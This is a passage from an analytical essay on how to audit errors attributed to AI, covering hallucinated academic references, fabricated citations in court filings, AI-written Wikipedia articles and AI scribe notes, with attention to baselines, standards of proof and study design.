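If each model kept inventing the same references, an investigator could ask a model for sources on the same subject and see whether the suspect reference came back. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes an early test in which ChatGPT invented five references on a medical topic. When the researchers asked again, it gave the same five titles with different years and PubMed numbers.

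In *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, Spennemann (2026) studied repetition in the Williamson and Piattoeva case. Among 137 papers that cited some version of the ghost, nearly 30% of cases were duplicates. Spennemann also had AI write ten essays on datafication and school governance. In these essays, 9.2% of the references were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the ghost.

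So two authors can cite the same ghost reference without copying from each other if a model gave it to both. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method of estimating copying from repeated misprints would count the second citation as a copy. But Spennemann's match does not prove that the model invented the ghost reference independently, because the reference was already online and the model could have found it there or learned it in training.

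An auditor may be able to tell from an invented name which model wrote a text and when. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked language models to make up experts and counted the names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66%, but a later version, Sonnet 4.6, used it in only 6%.

This works better for entirely fictional authors than for references, where models tend to borrow or imitate the names of real researchers. Neither name appears in GPTZero's list of 100. Brzozowski and Chung also gave each model only 30 prompts of each type, and some of these names belong to real people. A name that a model repeatedly invents is useful evidence, but the investigator needs to know how often the model produces it and whether the author could have found it elsewhere.

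### Drafts, chat logs and admissions

A record of how the author wrote the paper can be much stronger evidence than the reference itself. If a chat log shows the author asking for sources and a model replying with the same nonexistent reference, the model supplied it. The investigator should check that the author had not pasted the reference into the conversation earlier, since the model might only have repeated it. Even a complete log does not show whether the model invented the reference or found it on the web.

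Earlier drafts and edit histories show when a reference appeared and whether others appeared with it. An auditor can use them to tell twenty finished references pasted in at once from a list that someone built over several months. But the author could have pasted the twenty references from a chatbot, a reference manager or an old paper, and the edit history alone may not show which.

Links from ChatGPT sometimes carry a tracking tag that identifies it as the source. Such a tag is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find the page, but not that ChatGPT made the error. The page may be real and relevant, and the author may have mistyped its title. A missing tag is only weak evidence that no chatbot was used, because many chatbot references have no link and anyone can delete the tag.

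Dates help only if the author could not have chosen them. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research repository, for papers in two journals that do not exist. The records gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the server had registered 99% of their DOIs in March and April 2026. An investigator who trusted the stated dates would have ruled out recent language models. Registration times are harder to fake, as are the submission records that helped date the papers citing Williamson's ghost.

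Admissions can settle a case, but many explain only part of it. Retraction Watch describes an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* in which 12 of 14 references did not exist. The author said the list was sent to the journal by mistake, then supplied a second list with more nonexistent works, and finally one with real references. A mix-up would explain how the wrong list reached the journal, but not where the nonexistent references came from. The authors who corrected the "Mineclip" reference said a mistake had occurred in its "generation", which could refer to a chatbot or to a program that formats references.

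### When people and software both contribute

An auditor who asks whether AI produced an error may be asking whether a model created the false details or whether the citing author used a model, and these two questions can have different answers.

| Case | A model created the false details | The citing author used a model |
|---|---|---|
| A person copies a ghost that a model invented | Yes | No |
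| A model repeats a ghost that a person invented | No | Yes |
| A reference manager garbles a real reference | No | No |
| A model garbles a real reference while formatting it | Yes | Yes |

When a person copies a reference that AI made up, an audit of the literature should count the error as part of AI's effect. A university investigating that person's AI use should not count it, because copying the reference is not evidence of having used a chatbot.

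A model that repeats a human-made ghost reference, such as the Salton overview, spreads an error it did not create. Under the definition used here, the reference counts as hallucinated only if the model also changed its details. Whether AI increased the number of errors depends on what the author would otherwise have cited.

The NeurIPS paper "NFL-BA: Near-Field Light Bundle Adjustment for SLAM in Dynamic Lighting" cites a nonexistent paper on depth estimation. Ansari found the same reference in an early version of "NFL-BA: Improving endoscopic SLAM with near-field light bundle adjustment" and suggests that a language model learned it from that version in its training data. The titles are so similar that the papers probably belong to the same project. If so, the authors may have reused their own reference list, and an auditor would need to find out who made the error in the earlier version.

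Reference software can produce errors that look stranger than human slips. GPTZero's list includes a reference that gives the author as "Why Physically-Based Rendering" and the issue number as "127137". The journal, year and pages match a real article. Reference software may have mistaken a heading for the author's name and dropped the dash from the page range 127–137. A language model could have made the same errors, but they can be explained without one.

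The error can also come from a database behind an AI tool. When Tay checked 100 references from two academic search tools, his checker marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records. In one, the title's opening words "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen". An author who copied that reference would have used AI, but the error would have come from the record or the export software.

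*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports the NeurIPS board's suggestion that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference. The model could have garbled a real reference while formatting it. In that case AI caused the error, but the authors may still have chosen and read a real paper. An auditor can't tell whether they did from a formatted reference that lists the wrong names.

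### How much proof a penalty requires

An auditor who wants only a total does not have to classify each reference. If 100 unmatched references each have a 57% chance of being AI-made, the expected number of AI-made references is 57. Labelling all 100 as AI-made would overstate the total, and counting only those with near-certain proof would understate it.

A penalty requires a decision about one person. Suppose that wrongly punishing an author is 20 times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Punishment then makes sense only if the probability of guilt exceeds about 95%, or odds of 20 to 1. The 85% for a confirmed ghost on arXiv is below that threshold. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it to about 98%, but one accusation in 57 would still be wrong. Nobody has measured these ratios for human errors.

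arXiv has set a high standard of proof for its one-year ban. According to Tay, arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors failed to check AI-generated content. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before they can post them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy in a thread on X and gave three examples of such evidence: hallucinated references, a chatbot's comments left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody replaced.

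A chatbot's remark to its user, left in the middle of a paper, is hard to explain without AI. A nonexistent reference is weaker evidence, because the author may have copied it from another paper. Calling the reference "hallucinated" assumes that AI produced it, which arXiv would have to prove.

GPTZero faced a lower standard because it was publishing a list, not imposing a penalty. Its chief technology officer, Alex Cui, told Goldman that adding five nonexistent authors to a real paper is a mistake "no human would reasonably make". That argument is sensible for some entries on the list but weak for "DeepFM" or the garbled rendering article. GPTZero also told Goldman that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. This would support its case only if the share were lower among the other 4,788 papers, for which its report gives no figure.

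According to GPTZero, NeurIPS policy allows the conference to reject or revoke papers for hallucinated references. Its board responded to the findings by saying that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. GPTZero's page records only one author's reply, the "Mineclip" correction, in which the author supplied the right source and did not dispute that the published reference was wrong.

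Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 statement by the language-processing conference ACL on desk-rejecting papers with hallucinated references. A desk rejection turns a paper down without full peer review, so the author may have little chance to explain an error. If the rule applies only to references that AI hallucinated, an author could object that a reference manager or an earlier paper caused the error. If it covers any reference to a nonexistent work, the conference only has to show that the work does not exist, and the author can answer by producing it.

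Editors can apply such a rule without settling the cause. *When citations lead nowhere* (Han, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference as a promise that readers can find and check the evidence. A ghost reference breaks that promise whether a person or a model invented it. Editors could ask authors for a copy of any source the editors cannot find, which would also protect authors who cite archives or obscure reports. Editors could then correct or reject the paper without accusing anyone of using AI. An auditor should not treat the resulting rejections as a count of AI errors, because the rule would also catch ghost references that people invented.

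## Court filings, Wikipedia articles and clinical notes

Lawyers, Wikipedia editors and doctors also use language models to write, and each type of record poses a different problem for auditors. Nobody knows how many court filings people have checked for false citations. On Wikipedia, the best-known check of claims against sources covered only articles that a detector had already flagged. Hospitals have randomly assigned AI tools to doctors, the best design for finding a cause, but the main trials measured doctors' time and burnout, not the accuracy of their notes.

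### The database of court cases

In April 2025 the French researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting court cases that involved material invented by AI. The collection had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, requires a court or tribunal to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database excludes cases in which a court decides that a lawyer made up a precedent without AI.

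The database therefore can't supply a baseline. The rule keeps its count for the years before ChatGPT at or near zero, however many false citations people filed then.

Some entries also rest on a court's guess about the cause. In *Jones v. Simploy* (2024), a Missouri appeals court gave a self-represented claimant "the benefit of the doubt" and suspected AI rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead. Another entry concerns a filing to Spain's Constitutional Court with 19 fabricated citations. The lawyer blamed a database but offered no evidence. The court noted that the citations could have come from AI, a disorganised database or invention, but held that their origin was irrelevant because the lawyer had a duty to check them. Before ChatGPT, judges would have had to attribute the same filings to either carelessness or dishonesty.

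### More searching, more cases

*Ascertainment* is the process by which errors are found and reported. A false citation reaches Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a helper finds the decision. The count is roughly

*N* × *h* × *s*

where *N* is the number of filings, *h* is the share with hallucinated material, and *s* is the share of those that end up in the database. Suppose lawyers submit a million filings a year and 0.1% contain a hallucination. If *s* rises from 5% to 15%, the count triples from 50 to 150, although filings are no worse than before.

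The search has certainly intensified. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* describes lawyers who set alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases" and pass on what they find. Charlotin at first found three or four cases a month and later often received that many in a day. Some of that growth must come from an actual rise in cases, but the report gives no way to tell how much.

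Many cases still go unrecorded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) describes a search of Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Eight of the 11 opinions came from federal trial courts and only one from a state trial court. State trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely appear on Westlaw.

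The way cases are found can also distort comparisons between groups. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, used the database to analyse 114 American cases in which lawyers had filed inaccurate material, and found that solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the firms involved. To show that small firms are more prone to these errors, one would need to know what share of all filings they submit and whether large firms' mistakes are equally likely to appear in a judge's opinion.

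*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, reports one documented hallucination case per 41,000 American cases, based on some 955 documented cases and about 40 million cases filed since January 2023. But many of those 40 million cases probably never involved a brief that cited precedents. Clio also warns that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 200 million filings in those cases had a hallucinated citation, there would be 20,000 bad filings, and the documented cases would represent about 5% of them.

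### Are hallucination cases declining?

People have interpreted the recent numbers as showing both a rise and a fall in cases. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cited a public tracker with 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026, as a sign that the number of cases keeps growing. A month later, Robert reported that Charlotin's quarterly count had fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

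A backlog probably explains at least part of this fall. Charlotin added 879 cases to the database between 17 May 2026, when it held 1,455, and 23 November, when it held 2,334. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the decisions now listed date from after 17 May. The other 175 or so are older decisions that had not yet been added by that day. If a similar number are missing now, and most of them are recent, the drop from 435 to 376 could disappear once they are added, as could much of the fourth quarter's shortfall. A fairer comparison would use saved copies of the database to compare the third quarter as it looked on 23 November with the second quarter as it looked on 23 August.

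Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) found no steady improvement up to late 2025. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. They did not test 2026 models, so Charlotin may still be right about that year.

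Plaintiffs without a lawyer are also filing more cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share brought by these plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports almost the same rise, concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. Self-represented plaintiffs now file 55% more cases per quarter, so if their error rate per filing stayed the same, they would produce 55% more faulty filings.

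Self-represented litigants' complaints may also cite more law. In *The New Pro Se*, complaints with an AI-like style had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT. A complaint of the same length would therefore have about 50% more citations that could be wrong. If chatbots encouraged these people to sue and to cite more cases, the extra errors are part of AI's total effect, even if the error rate per citation hasn't changed. The self-represented share was almost level before ChatGPT and has since grown by about three percentage points a year. The timing is suggestive, but Cohen-Sasson does not claim to have shown that AI caused the surge.

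### False authorities before ChatGPT

Lawyers were misstating the law long before they had chatbots, though the sources cited here don't establish an error rate. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) notes that judges have always dealt with misquotations and even deliberate misrepresentations. The legal-writing expert Bryan Garner observes that lawyers often ignored decades of advice to check their citations. Alsbrook's *Strong Democracies Need Reliable Citations* (2025) cites a 2020 article in which Maggie Gardner argues that the quality of citations in federal court opinions had declined over time, despite the growing number of clerks who check them.

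Completely invented precedents seem to have been unusual. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson mention a 2009 ruling by a federal court in Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation. In a blog post about their study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they call such citations "exceedingly rare" before generative AI but do not measure how rare. They are probably right, since a judge who caught a lawyer inventing a case would have had good reason to say so in an opinion. However, nobody was running alerts for those opinions in 2009, so some may have gone unnoticed.

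The same study accidentally produced some evidence about ordinary mistakes. To build a test for citation checkers, the researchers took excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in them. While searching for the planted errors, an AI checker also came across more than ten mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659" when the case is at 276 F.3d 659. Another changed a word in a quotation, from "jurisdiction of" to "jurisdiction over".

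The test set should contain about 1,350 citations, so ten human errors would be roughly 0.7% of them. That is a loose minimum, because nobody tried to find every human error and the researchers had chosen appeals briefs for their high quality.

The *Vela* typo also shows a problem with how hallucinated citations are defined. In their test of ChatGPT, the researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. A human who mistypes a volume number can easily produce the same mismatch. An auditor who applied this definition to recent filings and assumed a human error rate of zero would blame AI for some typing errors.

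### What a random sample would add

An auditor could avoid the ascertainment problem by randomly sampling filings from before and after ChatGPT's release and checking every citation in them. The older filings would give a baseline, and the difference between the periods would not depend on which mistakes judges mentioned. The sample would also give an estimate of *s*. If it implied 10,000 faulty filings in a year for which the database lists 500, the database would be catching about 5% of them.

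Suppose 0.1% of filings contained an invented authority before ChatGPT and 1% do now. An auditor would need about 1,100 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for misquotation. If the share has risen only to 0.3%, the auditor would need about 7,800 from each.

Cohen-Sasson's collection of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, filed between 2018 and 2025, would be a convenient place to start. It covers only two broad types of case and only complaints available on CourtListener, a free archive of court records, so the result might not apply to other filings, and briefs by lawyers would need a separate sample.

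Checking the citations would be harder than drawing the sample. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

A checker that relies on free archives could create a false trend. If lawyers now cite more obscure cases because a chatbot suggested them, the checker will flag more real cases in recent filings than in old ones. The real cases that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly famous, with a median of over 500 citations each, while the median for one of the GPT-4o models was 105. A person with access to a commercial database should look up every flagged citation, ideally without knowing when the filing was made.

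### AI-written articles on Wikipedia

Auditors can easily draw a random sample of Wikipedia articles because every article and every past version is public. Most audits have used this access to estimate how many articles AI wrote, not how many contain errors.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate by running two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They had set each detector's threshold to flag no more than 1% of articles from a placebo period before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the 1% leaves the study's headline figure of 4.36%. Binoculars flagged 96, which gives 2.3% after the same subtraction.

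The overlap between the detectors in the new articles is good evidence that they were picking up something real. Both flagged the same 45 new articles, whereas two detectors that flagged articles at random would have agreed on about five. Among the old articles, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31, with no overlap, as expected if these were unrelated mistakes.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many AI articles both detectors missed. About 29 of each detector's flags on new articles are probably false, which leaves 127 for GPTZero and 67 for Binoculars. Binoculars' 67 include the 45 that GPTZero also caught, so GPTZero seems to catch about two thirds of AI articles. The total is then

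127 × 67 / 45 ≈ 189

or 6.5% of the new articles. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that an article missed by one detector is no more likely to be missed by the other. In practice both probably miss heavily edited text, so the true share may be higher.

Brooks and colleagues also found that the flagged articles had fewer references and fewer connections to the rest of Wikipedia than new articles in general. Both differences suggest lower quality, but neither shows whether the articles are accurate.

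### Flagged articles that failed verification

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, describes its audit in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). The organisation ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 articles by people in its programmes, and Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%). About half of the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles and reading their sources.

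More than two thirds of them failed verification. They contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the information was not in those sources. In the terms used here, these are quotation errors.

The two-thirds figure covers only articles that Pangram flagged, so it does not show how much worse they were than the other 2,900. New editors also make this mistake without AI. They may add a sentence from memory and attach a source that looks relevant, or insert a new claim in front of an existing footnote.

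William Walden and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 27% of the claims they examined in Wikipedia articles on notable people had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited for them. People probably wrote most of that text, since most of Wikipedia is older than ChatGPT.

However, Walden's figure is a share of claims and Wiki Education's is a share of articles. If 27% of claims fail and an article has ten cited claims, the chance that at least one fails is

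1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 96%

if failures are independent. Failures probably cluster in bad articles, which would lower the figure, but most articles of that length could still have one. If Wiki Education failed an article for a single unsupported sentence, two thirds would not be unusual.

Wiki Education also found that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles, which is much stronger evidence that something was wrong with them. If each claim independently had a 27% chance of failing, all the claims in a ten-claim article would fail in about one article in 500,000. Even allowing for clustering and stricter reviewers, ordinary human carelessness is a poor explanation for a whole group of such articles. A chatbot that wrote the text first and attached sources afterwards would produce this pattern.

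To measure the difference properly, reviewers could mix the flagged articles with 178 unflagged ones on similar subjects and check the same number of claims in each, without knowing which articles had been flagged. An auditor could also compare new articles with ones written before ChatGPT, but should use the old articles as they stood soon after their creation, because other editors have had years to correct the current versions.

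Wiki Education brings in about 19% of all new active editors on the English Wikipedia, so its results matter for the whole site. But people who join a training programme may write differently from those who start alone. The programme has also changed since the review. In the first half of 2026, it automatically emailed participants whose text Pangram flagged, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). If fewer of its articles now fail verification, the emails may be the reason. The organisation treats a flag as a reason to check the text more closely, not as proof that AI wrote it.

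### Errors in doctors' own notes

Doctors write a note after each visit to record what the patient said, what the examination showed and what should happen next. An *AI scribe* records the conversation and drafts this note for the doctor to correct and sign. Doctors' own notes have long included things that never happened, but when an AI draft does so, people call it a hallucination.

Saul Weiner and colleagues measured errors in physicians' notes in a study published in 2020. Actors posing as patients carried hidden recorders on 105 visits to 36 physicians, and the researchers compared each note with the recording. They found 636 errors, and 90% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, but 181 were reported findings that the recordings did not support, an average of 1.7 per note.

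Other studies looked for errors in other ways and got very different rates.

| Study | How errors were found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weiner and colleagues, 2020 | Hidden recordings | 90% of notes had an error |
| Carl Berdahl and colleagues, 2019 | Recordings in emergency departments | 38.5% of the body systems that trainee doctors said they had asked about were confirmed |
| Sigall Bell and colleagues, 2020 | Survey of patients who had read their notes | 21% of patients reported a mistake |

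Patients miss omissions and technical errors that a recording reveals, which is probably why Bell's figure is so much lower. If an auditor checked AI drafts against recordings but relied on patients to check human notes, the AI drafts would appear far worse even if both were equally accurate.

In a fairer comparison in 2025, Erin Palm and colleagues had an AI scribe and medical experts write notes from recordings of the same 97 visits. Reviewers who did not know which was which scored the experts' notes slightly higher, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.20. They found invented content in nearly a third of the AI notes and about a fifth of the experts' notes. Without the experts' notes, an auditor would have attributed all of the invented content in the AI notes to the use of AI, instead of only the roughly one third that exceeded the experts' rate.

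Neither side of this comparison quite matches ordinary practice. The experts could listen to the recording, whereas a busy doctor often writes from memory hours later. Nobody had corrected the AI drafts, although doctors are supposed to do so before signing.

### Why random assignment helps

If a hospital lets doctors choose whether to use a scribe, those who do may, for example, be further behind with their paperwork, more interested in technology, or more likely to see patients with simple complaints than those who don't. Any of these differences could affect how many errors they make.

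If the hospital assigns scribes at random instead, the two groups differ only by chance before the trial begins. They also work in the same months with the same record software, so a new template or billing rule affects both. The control group's error rate therefore directly estimates the counterfactual, *c*, which auditors of papers and court filings have to guess from older records. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of being given a scribe.

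The randomised trials published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 had this advantage but addressed other questions. Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual way of working. Physicians given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. Majid Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians a scribe at randomly assigned starting times and mainly measured their well-being. The clinicians reported less burnout.

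Lukac and colleagues asked doctors about accuracy, and those who used the AI scribes said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. This is a useful safety warning, but the control group had no drafts to rate, so the answers cannot show whether the scribes raised or lowered the number of errors in patients' records.

### A trial that measured accuracy

A trial of accuracy would need recordings of visits both with and without an AI scribe. The scribe already records its visits, but an ordinary visit leaves only the note, and a reviewer cannot tell from the note alone that the doctor never listened to the patient's lungs. If reviewers had audio only for the scribe group, they would find more errors there because they could check those notes against the recordings.

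Such a trial would also have to be larger than it first appears. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. If a scribe adds 0.3 errors to each note it drafts, the average difference between the groups is then just 0.1 errors per note. Weiner's notes had about six errors each. If the number of errors varies from note to note as random counts do, the required number of notes in each group is about

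*n* = 7.84 × (6.0 + 6.1) / 0.1² ≈ 9,500

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could reduce this number by randomising visits instead of doctors, so that each doctor uses the scribe for some patients and not for others. If doctors followed the assignment, the difference would be the full 0.3 errors, and about 1,070 notes of each kind would be enough. Counting only invented findings would reduce the number further, to around 330, because these are rarer in human notes and an extra 0.3 is easier to detect. This design also compares each doctor's scribe notes with their other notes. However, a doctor who gets used to correcting AI drafts may start writing the other notes differently.

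Reviewers should grade the draft to find the scribe's errors, and also grade the signed note to see which of them stay in the patient's record after the doctor has had a chance to fix them.
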